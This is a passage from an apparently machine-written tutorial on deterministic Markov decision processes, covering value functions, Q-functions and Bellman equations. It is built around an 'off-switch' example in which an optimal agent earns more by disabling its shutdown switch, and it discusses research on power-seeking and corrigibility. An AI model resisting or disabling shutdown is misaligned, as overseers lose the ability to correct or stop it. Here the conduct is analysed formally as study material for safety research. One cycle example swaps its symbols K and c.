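# Deterministic Markov decision processes: value functions, Q-functions and optimal policies

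## What a deterministic Markov decision process is and how to set one up

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. At each step, the agent is in one of a set of states. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to the next state, where it acts again. In the general model the next state depends partly on chance, but in the deterministic model each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. A production schedule fits this description, and so does a language model that extends a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

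Richard Bellman developed the model at the RAND Corporation. In autobiographical passages reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he recalls that a colleague there suggested multistage decision processes as a topic in the summer of 1949. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described such a system by its "state variables", and Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, supplied the name. ("Markovian" refers to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random sequences whose next step depends only on the present one.) Ronald Howard came to the subject by working out how Sears, Roebuck should mail its catalogues. Howard (2002) recalls a model with about 50 states, one transition per season, and profit minus the cost of the catalogues as reward. The best mailing policy was not the one with the largest immediate profit,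 and the predicted improvement of a few percent came to several million dollars a year. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, adopted the model later. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, cite a 1969 work by Andreae as the earliest case they know of. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, now count the fine-tuning of language models among the field's central uses.

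AI safety researchers use the model to turn loose predictions into ones that others can check. The prediction "a capable AI will resist shutdown" doesn't specify what the AI gains by running or how the shutdown works. In a decision process, it becomes the claim that, given these states, actions and rewards, the policy with the highest return avoids the action that leads to shutdown. That claim is either true or false, and a reader who doubts it can look for the assumption it depends on. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves theorems of this type. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) expresses shutdown resistance as an inequality: whenever continuing has a strictly higher value, the optimal agent does not switch itself off. Thorstad, who is sceptical of the alarming conclusions, notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*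 (2026) that some authors use formal models to argue that shutdown is a hard problem and others use them to argue that it is not.

### The parts of the model

A deterministic Markov decision process has a set of states $S$, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions for each state $s$. The transition function $f$ gives the next state $f(s,a)$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking $a$ in $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it is one step away and for about 0.35 if it is ten steps away.

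A step is a decision point and need not last a fixed amount of time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of its reward. The agent may know exactly how the reward is calculated, but it cannot simply change the result. A modeller who wants to study an agent that tampers with its reward has to include tampering as an action that leads to a state with different rewards.

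A path is a sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots$, in which each state follows from the one before by $f$. The return of a path is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots$$

A path that pays 1 at every step has return $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. (Textbooks disagree about numbering. Sutton and Barto give the reward for the action at step $t$ the index $t+1$, while Chen and colleagues give it the index $t$, as here. The return is the same.)

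A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action for each state. In passages reprinted by Dreyfus, Bellman describes his shock at noticing that the solution to a planning problem is "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do; a policy", where one might expect a list of moves. Bellman had built the theory for random processes and only later saw that it also applied to deterministic control. A policy can also be random, with a set probability for each action in a state, or change over time. Unless stated otherwise, policies here are deterministic and the same at every step.

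In the general, stochastic model, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ takes the place of $f(s,a)$. It is the chance that $a$ in $s$ leads to $s'$. One policy can then produce many different paths from the same start, and the quantity of interest is the average return over all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big], \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

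The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for that average, the expectation. A deterministic process is the special case in which $P(s' \mid s,a)$ equals 1 for $s' = f(s,a)$ and 0 for every other state. From a given start, a policy then produces one path with probability 1. The average over a single possibility is just that possibility, so the expectation drops out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\pi(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

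Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, write the value of a policy in this way. They also treat the case where the agent observes its rewards with random noise, so "deterministic" refers primarily to the transitions.

Two facts about paths follow and make hand calculation possible. First, the start state and the list of actions fix the whole path, as Bertsekas (2019) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*. One can therefore draw the process as a graph, with states as nodes and actions as arrows, and read a plan as a route through it. Second, if there are finitely many states, a path under a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from there it repeats the same loop forever.

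### The off-switch example

A deterministic Markov decision process with three states can model an agent that has a job to do and an off switch. If the agent does the job, it receives a large reward and its operators then switch it off. It can instead spend a step disabling the switch, which forfeits the large reward but lets it keep collecting a small one indefinitely.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
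|---|---|---|---|
| Start | serve | 4 | Off |
| Start | disable | 0 | Working |
| Working | continue | 1 | Working |
| Working | stop | 0 | Off |
| Off | stay | 0 | Off |

A deterministic policy picks one of two actions in Start and one of two in Working. In Off there is nothing to pick. That makes $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$ policies:

| Policy | Path from Start | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| serve, continue | Start, Off, Off, … | 4, 0, 0, … |
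| serve, stop | Start, Off, Off, … | 4, 0, 0, … |
| disable, continue | Start, Working, Working, … | 0, 1, 1, … |
| disable, stop | Start, Working, Off, … | 0, 0, 0, … |

The two policies that serve follow the same path from Start, so a list of moves would not distinguish them. They are different policies because they assign different actions to Working, a state that neither reaches from Start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, serving has return 4, and disabling the switch and then continuing has return $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \cdots = 9$.

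The numbers are made up, but the structure occurs in current research. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a learning agent (the "child") can switch off its supervisor (the "mother"), who otherwise interrupts its reward. This takes the current step and gives a return of $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, where $r$ is the agent's uninterrupted reward per step. With $r = 1$, this is the return of "disable, continue". A more cautious model would include chance. In a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to press it, and each choice only changes the probability that somebody presses the button. The off-switch example is the extreme case, in which shutdown is certain if the agent leaves the switch alone and, once the switch is disabled, happens only if the agent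 chooses it. This is unrealistic, but it lets one work out every number in the example by hand.

### What the state has to contain

"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the next state and the reward do not depend on anything that happened earlier. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends reading this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world. Almost any process can satisfy it if the modeller includes enough information in the state. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* call such a state a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the past that is as good for predicting the future as the past itself. Without such a state, an agent may have to consult its entire history before each decision.

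The condition fails if, for example, a modeller records only whether the agent is On or Off, which is all an observer can see from outside, and gives the agent two buttons. The work button makes the agent serve in Start and continue in Working. The switch button disables the off switch in Start and stops the agent in Working. The underlying process is unchanged, but Start and Working have merged into the single state On.

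Pressing the work button in On now sometimes earns 4 and leads to Off, and sometimes earns 1 and leads back to On. No function $f$ can return both. The fault is easy to see in a log of the agent's runs, where two entries have the same state and action but different outcomes. If the modeller is sure that the process is deterministic, one such pair proves that the state leaves something out.

A modeller who expects randomness can easily miss this and estimate a probability instead. They would estimate the chance that the work button leads to Off as 100% using runs that open with that button, but as zero using runs that open with the switch button and then press the work button nine times. A real transition probability does not depend on which policy produced the data, so collecting data under a second policy is a good way to test the estimate.

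The error also removes policies. A policy for the merged model must assign the same button to On every time. Always pressing the work button gives 4 and then nothing. Always pressing the switch button disables the switch and then stops the agent, for a return of 0. No policy produces the path that disables the switch and then keeps working, which has a return of 9. Someone who searched this model flawlessly for the best policy would therefore find that the agent works and then goes to Off without disabling the switch.

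Adding one bit to the state, recording whether the agent has disabled the switch, repairs the model. "On, switch intact" is Start and "On, switch disabled" is Working. A modeller who does not know which fact is missing can always repair the model by using the whole history of states, actions and rewards as the state, since the state then contains everything in the past that could matter. But this makes the state space much larger. With two actions per step, there can be $2^t$ different histories after $t$ steps, over a million after twenty, and the agent never sees the same state twice.

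The practical task is to keep the part of the history that matters and drop the rest. Bellman's 1957 paper does this for a machine with $k$ possible sources of failure, where the risk from each source depends on how many items the machine has produced. Bellman reduces the long production record to a state of $k$ counters $(n_1, \dots, n_k)$, where $n_i$ is the number of items produced since somebody last examined source $i$. "Running" would be a poor choice of state because it would not distinguish a machine that someone inspected a moment ago from one that nobody has looked at for months.

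Bertsekas schedules four operations, A, B, C and D, on one machine, with a setup cost for passing from each operation to the next. He describes the state as the set of operations already performed, but that set is not quite enough, because the next setup cost also depends on which operation came last. The minimum cost of finishing is 5 after A then C, but 3 after C then A. The accompanying graph distinguishes these cases by recording the complete order, which is more than the problem needs. The set plus the last operation is sufficient. For example, A, C, B and C, A, B leave the same remaining choices and costs.

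The choice of what to include in the state also matters in safety models. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies a robot with one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, and the robot can enable or disable both. The model's six states record whether the robot is active, paused or destroyed and, unless it is destroyed, which buttons work. If the states didn't record which buttons work, the model would lose the robot's reason for tampering with them, as in the example above.

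A different problem arises if the state includes the switch's condition but the agent cannot observe it. The agent's observations are then not Markov, even though the process is. The standard remedy is to define a new process whose state is the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the original process. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* states its shutdown inequality for beliefs in this sense.

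### Rewards on states, on actions or on transitions

A reward can depend on the state, $r(s)$; on the state and action, $r(s,a)$; or on the whole transition, $r(s,a,s')$. The transition form is natural when an action's outcome is uncertain and the reward depends on that outcome. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a can-collecting robot that searches with a low battery either collects some cans or runs out of power, which gives a reward of $-3$. In a deterministic process, the transition form adds nothing to $r(s,a)$, because the next state is always $f(s,a)$ and so $r(s,a,f(s,a))$ depends only on $s$ and $a$.

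Rewards on actions suit problems in which actions cost money, such as printing a catalogue or repairing a machine. Rewards on states suit an agent that cares about how the world is, not how it got that way. They also simplify proofs about many reward functions at once, because each reward function is then a list with one number per state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) describes the theorems of Turner and colleagues in terms of a decision-maker that takes a reward function over states as input and selects a policy that is optimal for it.

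Converting between rewards on actions and rewards on states can change the problem if the modeller doesn't check the result. In the off-switch example, the reward of 4 belongs to the action "serve". Suppose someone needs rewards on states and puts the 4 on Start, because the agent receives it there. Now every action in Start gives a reward of 4, including "disable". At $\gamma = 0.9$, disabling the switch and continuing has return $4 + 9 = 13$, against 4 for serving, so the agent no longer has to give up the immediate 4 to get the later reward. The modeller can catch this mistake by checking whether any two actions in the same state should give different immediate rewards, since rewards on states can't represent that difference.

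Putting the reward of 4 on Off is worse, since the agent would then receive 4 at every step forever. Instead, we can add a new state, Served, between Start and Off. Its reward must be $4/\gamma$, about 4.44 at $\gamma = 0.9$, because the agent now receives it one step later. "Stop" also needs a change, because a reward of 1 on Working applies even on the step in which the agent stops, where the original reward is 0. In general, for $\gamma$ above 0, we can include the previous state and action in the current state and give the reward for them there, multiplied by $1/\gamma$. This reproduces every return exactly, provided the start state itself has a reward of 0. However, the new process is larger and has different states, so a theorem about the number of states or about comparisons between reward assignments may give a different answer for it.

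### A fixed horizon or an endless process

A process can end after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or run forever. A fixed horizon suits tasks with a known end, like Bertsekas's four operations, and needs no discounting because finitely many rewards have a finite sum. An endless process does need discounting. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of lecture notes, compares a policy that earns 1 per step with one that earns 2. Both undiscounted sums are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the policies. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the returns are 10 and 20. The notes also interpret discounting as a process that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The expected number of steps is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the discounted return equals the average total reward before the end. An endless discounted process is therefore a reasonable model of one that will end at some unknown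 time.

With a fixed horizon, the best action may depend on how much time is left. In an example from MIT, a state with a reward of 5 is one step away and another with a reward of 100 is two steps away. The agent should take the 5 if it has one step left and head for the 100 if it has two or more. The state must therefore include the number of steps left, or equivalently, the policy must have a separate rule for each number. If the process never ends, the agent faces the same future from a given state whenever it arrives there, so one rule per state is enough.

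Leaving the number of remaining steps out of the state is another way to break the Markov condition. If the off-switch example runs for ten steps without discounting, an agent in Working that keeps continuing will collect 9 when nine steps remain and 1 when one step remains. A table with a single entry for Working cannot hold both values. The mistake shows up as returns that get smaller towards the end of the run, even though they all start from the same state under the same policy.

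Choosing the horizon length takes as much care as choosing the clock. Over $H$ undiscounted steps, disabling the switch and continuing collects a reward of $H-1$, while serving collects 4. Serving therefore collects more in three-step runs (4 against 2), but disabling collects more in six-step runs (5 against 4) and ten-step runs (9 against 4). An evaluator who cut off every run after three steps would conclude that a reward-maximising agent leaves the switch alone, but doubling the run length would reverse that conclusion.

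An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows a less obvious failure. A designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, treats each attempt as a separate run, and adds up the rewards without discounting. The robot does not get any faster, because every path that eventually reaches the exit has return 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Discounting fixes this by giving faster escapes a higher return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, escaping on the tenth action has return 0.39 and escaping on the twentieth has return 0.14. Giving a reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze also works.

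### Shutdown as an absorbing state

An absorbing state is one that no action leaves: $f(s,a) = s$ for every action $a$. If every action there gives a reward of 0, an endless process can represent one that ends. For example, if a run gives rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and then enters such a state, its undiscounted sum is 3 whether we add the first three rewards or all of them, and the two sums also agree with discounting. MIT's example is a machine that washes and paints objects. Ejecting a painted object gives a reward of 10, after which the object stays ejected and every further action gives 0. The 10 is the reward for the action that ends the process, as the 4 is for "serve".

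Simulators usually begin a new run as soon as the old one ends, and a common mistake is to model that reset as a transition from Off to Start. In the off-switch example, the agent could then serve, restart and serve again, with rewards 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $4/(1-0.81)$, about 21, which is more than the 9 for disabling the switch. The agent would therefore not disable its off switch, whereas in the correct model it would, because serving returns only 4. A modeller can catch the error by computing the return from Off, which should be 0 but is about 19 in the faulty model.

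Sometimes, though, the reset is real. If the operators switch the same agent back on for its next job, and the reward from that job counts towards its return, then the agent can leave Off, and making Off an absorbing state overstates what the agent gives up by allowing shutdown. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* treats a destroyed robot as destroyed forever but a paused robot as being in an ordinary state. An absorbing state is the right model for a shutdown that is final from the agent's point of view, and anyone who uses one should be able to explain why the shutdown is final.

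The reward of 0 is a further assumption, and some results depend on it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that the optimal agent carries on because all rewards after the off action are zero, which gives that action value 0, while carrying on has positive value. This proof requires the off action itself to have reward 0. "Serve" also leads to Off, but has value 4. If rewards are assigned to states, the shutdown state can have any reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example in which the shutdown state has reward 3, no other state has more than 2, and the agent prefers to shut down.

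Even the number of states that represent "off" can matter. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave but can move around in freely, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If every state in Dreamland gives a reward of 0, each path has the same return as before, so the change is only a relabelling. But in their theorems, Turner and colleagues compare how many ways of distributing rewards over the states favour each option. Once Dreamland is large enough, more of them favour entering it than staying active.

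## Working out the value of a given policy

The value of a policy depends on the state in which the agent starts. For any policy $\pi$, good or bad, the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q-function, or action-value function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Here $a$ can be any action available in $s$, not only $\pi(s)$. Setting $a = \pi(s)$ gives $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$.

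### Splitting off the first reward

Let $s_0 = s, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the path that $\pi$ traces from $s$. Taking the first reward out of the return, and one factor of $\gamma$ out of the rest, gives

$$V^\pi(s) = r(s_0,\pi(s_0)) + \gamma\,\big[\, r(s_1,\pi(s_1)) + \gamma\, r(s_2,\pi(s_2)) + \cdots \big].$$

The bracket is the return from starting in $s_1$ and following the same policy, which is $V^\pi(s_1)$. Since $s_1 = f(s,\pi(s))$,

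$$V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\, V^\pi(f(s,\pi(s))).$$

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. The same step gives the Q-function, in the form used by Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, V^\pi(f(s,a)).$$

The derivation assumes that the policy is the same at every step. If the policy changed over time, the bracketed term would be the value of a different policy.

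There is one Bellman equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution. To see why there can't be two, suppose two tables of values both satisfy the equations, and let $D(s)$ be the difference between the tables at $s$. The rewards cancel, which leaves $D(s) = \gamma D(s_1)$, and applying this $t$ times gives $D(s) = \gamma^t D(s_t)$. Since $D$ has finitely many entries and $\gamma^t$ shrinks to 0 as $t$ grows, $D(s)$ must be 0. We can therefore check a claimed value table by substituting it into the equations, without adding up any infinite sums. For example, if an agent always continues in Working, a value of 10 for that state satisfies its equation because $10 = 1 + 0.9 \times 10$.

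### Paths that end in a cycle

Under a fixed policy, every path in a finite process ends in a loop. With $n$ states, the first repeat comes within $n$ steps, because $n$ steps pass through $n+1$ states, counting the start. The path therefore consists of a lead-in that never repeats a state, followed by a cycle that goes on forever. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025) call such a path "lasso-shaped" in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Goenka, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* that the lasso from $s$ completely determines $V^\pi(s)$. Two policies that trace the same lasso from a state therefore have the same value there, even if they differ elsewhere.

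The lasso turns the infinite sum into a finite one. Suppose the lead-in takes $p$ steps (possibly none), the cycle takes $c$ steps, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. One trip round the cycle, discounted back to its first step, is worth

$$K = r_p + \gamma\, r_{p+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{c-1} r_{p+c-1}.$$

The agent is then back at the first state of the cycle, $c$ steps later. If $C$ is the value of that state, $C = K + \gamma^c C$, so $C = K/(1-\gamma^c)$. Adding the lead-in gives

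$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{p-1} \gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^p\, \frac{K}{1-\gamma^c}.$$

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, A and B, with a reward of 2 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. Starting from A, the agent is already on the cycle, which has length $K = 2$ and discounted reward $c = 2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of A is $2/(1-0.81) \approx 10.53$. From B the agent receives 0 and then moves to A, so the value of B is $0.9 \times 10.53 \approx 9.47$. A steady reward of 1 per step has the same long-run average and is worth 10, halfway between the two. The usual mistake is to divide by $1-\gamma$ instead of $1-\gamma^K$ when the cycle has more than one step. Here that would give 20, the value of receiving 2 at every step.

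To find the value of every state, it helps to draw the policy as a graph with one arrow out of each state. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (Post and Ye, 2012) describes this graph as one or more cycles with paths leading into them. One can compute the values on each cycle and then work backwards along the paths, using the Bellman equation once per state. This shortcut usually doesn't work with random transitions, because a state can have several possible successors and one has to solve the equations together.

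Asadi and colleagues judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step, which rewards in the lead-in don't affect. In the off-switch example, an agent that serves therefore has average reward 0, however large the reward for serving. With discounting, rewards in the lead-in do affect the policy's value, and serving has value 4.

### The four policies of the off-switch example

Off is worth 0 under every policy. Working is worth 10 if the agent continues there and 0 if it stops. Serving from Start is worth 4, and disabling from Start is worth 0.9 times the value of Working.

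| Policy | $V$(Start) | $V$(Working) | $Q$(Start, serve) | $Q$(Start, disable) | $Q$(Working, continue) | $Q$(Working, stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| serve, continue | 4 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| serve, stop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| disable, continue | 9 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| disable, stop | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entries of 1 for continuing belong to the policies that stop in Working. They are smaller than the entries of 10 because the Q-function allows only one departure from the policy. The agent continues once, collects 1, returns to Working, and then follows the policy and stops.

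### Discounted visit counts

The Bellman equations for all states fit into one matrix equation. List the states in the order Start, Working, Off. Let $r_\pi$ be the column of rewards that the policy collects in each state, and let $P_\pi$ have a row for each state, with a 1 in the column of the next state and 0 elsewhere. Then $V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, and solving for $V^\pi$ gives

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi,$$

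where $I$ is the identity matrix. For "disable, continue" at $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9\,P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the last matrix by $r_\pi$ gives the values 9, 10 and 0.

The inverse $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ exists for every policy when $\gamma < 1$. Chen and colleagues prove this by writing it as a geometric series, $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \cdots$. In $P_\pi^t$, row $s$ has a 1 in the column of the state reached from $s$ after $t$ steps, and 0 elsewhere. The $(s,s')$ entry of the inverse is therefore a discounted count of visits to $s'$ on the path from $s$, where a visit at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. In the example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that begins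 in Start is there once, with weight 1, and in Working at every later step, with total weight $0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 9$. Each row sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

Writing $N^\pi(s,s')$ for these counts, the value of a policy is

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} N^\pi(s,s')\, r(s',\pi(s')).$$

The counts depend on the transitions, the policy and the discount factor, but not on the rewards, so the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. If the reward for continuing in Working were 0.5 instead of 1, the value of "disable, continue" from Start would be $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$, which we can calculate without tracing the path again. Therefore, if no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no value of the policy changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Chen and colleagues derive this bound from the matrix form.

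Visit counts describe what an agent can do from a state before any rewards are specified. For a two-step cycle the counts are $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 5.26 and 4.74 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and twice the first count is the 10.53 found above. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which places rewards on states, collects the counts of all policies from a given state into a set. In the off-switch example, the set for Start has three members: $(1, 0, 9)$ for both policies that serve, $(1, 9, 0)$ for "disable, continue" and $(1, 0.9, 8.1)$ for "disable, stop". The set for Off has only one, $(0, 0, 10)$.

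Post and Ye add up the counts over all starting states and call the total for each action its flux. Under "disable, continue" the flux is 1 for disabling, 19 for continuing and 10 for staying in Off. They prove that an action on a lead-in has a flux of at most $n$, the number of states, while an action on a cycle has a flux of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. With three states and $\gamma = 0.99$, these bounds are 3 and 100. So for a patient agent, most of the value usually comes from the cycle it ends up in.

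Conventions for scaling by $1-\gamma$ differ, which causes mistakes when people copy formulas. Chen and colleagues multiply the counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1, which turns $(1, 9, 0)$ into $(0.1, 0.9, 0)$. If the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, these are the probabilities that it ends in each state. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the values by $1-\gamma$ too, so in their units "disable, continue" is worth 0.9 from Start.

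### The advantage and the performance difference lemma

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the change in return if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Post and Ye call it the gain, as do Goenka and colleagues. The policy's own action always has advantage 0. Under "serve, continue", disabling the switch has advantage $9 - 4 = 5$, and stopping in Working has advantage $0 - 10 = -10$.

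A new policy may depart from the old one many times, and in states that the old one never reaches. The performance difference lemma gives the exact effect of the whole change. Let $\pi'$ be the new policy, let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be *its* path, and let $a_t = \pi'(s_t)$. Then

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t).$$

The proof, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out for random transitions, is short. By the definitions of $Q^\pi$ and the advantage,

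$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps from 0 to $m$. Each $\gamma^{t+1} V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the negative term of the following step, and only the two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_0) + \gamma^{m+1} V^\pi(s_{m+1}).$$

As $m$ grows, the sum of rewards approaches $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$ and the last term goes to zero. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names Kakade and Langford's paper as one of the first to state the lemma for discounted processes.

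If the policy changes from "serve, continue" to "disable, continue", the new path takes one action with advantage 5 and then agrees with the old policy. The sum is therefore 5, which matches the rise in the value from Start from 4 to 9. If the policy changes to "disable, stop" instead, the advantages are 5 at the first step and $-10$ at the second, so the discounted sum is $5 - 0.9 \times 10 = -4$ and the value falls from 4 to 0.

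The second change shows why the advantages must be summed along the new policy's path. The old policy goes from Start straight to Off. Summing along that path would include the 5 but miss the $-10$ in Working, predicting a gain of 5 from a change that loses 4. With random transitions, the path becomes a distribution over states, but the same rule holds. In the version in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025), the weights are the new policy's normalised visit counts. This makes the rule hard for a learning program to apply, because its data come from the policy it already has. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), which looks for an alternative to cautious policy updates, also splits the improvement into the old policy's advantages and the new policy's visits.

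Kakade and Langford's own remedy is to change the policy only partly, so that in every state the agent takes the new policy's action with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy's action otherwise. If the new policy's advantage, averaged over the old policy's visits, is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement. For the change from "serve, continue" to "disable, stop", $\alpha = 0.05$ raises the value from Start to 4.09, because an agent that has disabled the switch will probably keep working for a while. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the value falls to 2.41.

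The lemma also bounds the loss from using an inaccurate value table. Suppose every entry of an estimate $\tilde V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^\pi$, and a new policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest $r(s,a) + \gamma \tilde V(f(s,a))$. The error in each action's estimated value is at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the chosen action's value under $Q^\pi$ is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ below that of $\pi$'s action. Every advantage along the new path is then at least $-2\gamma\varepsilon$, and the total loss is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Kakade and Langford cite this bound as a weakness of the method. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $18\varepsilon$.

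### Mistaking $Q^\pi$ for $Q^*$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve after taking $a$ in $s$, and people often mistake a table of $Q^\pi$ for $Q^*$. Suppose an evaluator studies an agent that follows "serve, stop". They force it to disable the switch a few times and measure a return of 0, compared with 4 for serving. The 0 is the correct value of disabling the switch for an agent that then stops. For an agent that keeps working, the value is 9, which is also $Q^*$. The measurement therefore doesn't show that disabling the switch is of no use to a reward-maximising agent. Averaging the returns in an agent's logs has the same limitation, because those returns depend on what that agent did next.

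If a new policy differs from $\pi$ only by choosing actions with positive advantage, every term in the performance difference lemma is zero or more, so no state can lose value. Goenka and colleagues state the stronger standard result that every state with a switched action strictly gains. An action with negative advantage can still be part of a better policy. Under "serve, stop", disabling has advantage $-4$, yet "disable, continue" is better by 5. The advantages along the new path are $-4$ at the first step and 1 at every later step, so their discounted sum is $-4 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = -4 + 9 = 5$.

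Picking the highest-valued action in each state from one policy's table can lead away from the optimal policy. In the table for "disable, stop", serving (4) beats disabling (0) and continuing (1) beats stopping (0), so the improved policy is "serve, continue", which no longer disables the switch. In the new policy's table, disabling is worth 9, so the next round restores it.

Policy iteration repeats these two steps, evaluating a policy and then switching to the actions that look best. It took two rounds here, but Zhong and Ye construct deterministic processes with at most two actions per state on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states.

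## The Bellman optimality equations and why they have one solution

Policy iteration finds the optimal values by improving one policy after another. The optimal values also satisfy equations of their own, in which no particular policy appears. Define

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi(s), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where the maxima run over all policies. In the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$, each of these values is the largest entry in a column of the table of four policies. But a process with 50 states and two actions in each has $2^{50}$ policies, about $10^{15}$, and nobody can tabulate them all. Bellman blamed this "excessive dimensionality" on a demand for too much information, since an agent that knows what to do now doesn't yet need to know what it will do later.

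"All policies" can refer to different classes of policy. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) takes the maximum over deterministic policies, while the lecture notes *MDP Basics* also allow policies that randomise or depend on the whole history. Allowing more policies could raise the maximum value, and each state might need a different policy to reach its maximum. The proof below rules out both possibilities for discounted processes.

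### The equations and the principle of optimality

The Bellman optimality equations are

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V^*(f(s,a)) \,\big],$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(f(s,a),a').$$

Two identities link them:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, V^*(f(s,a)).$$

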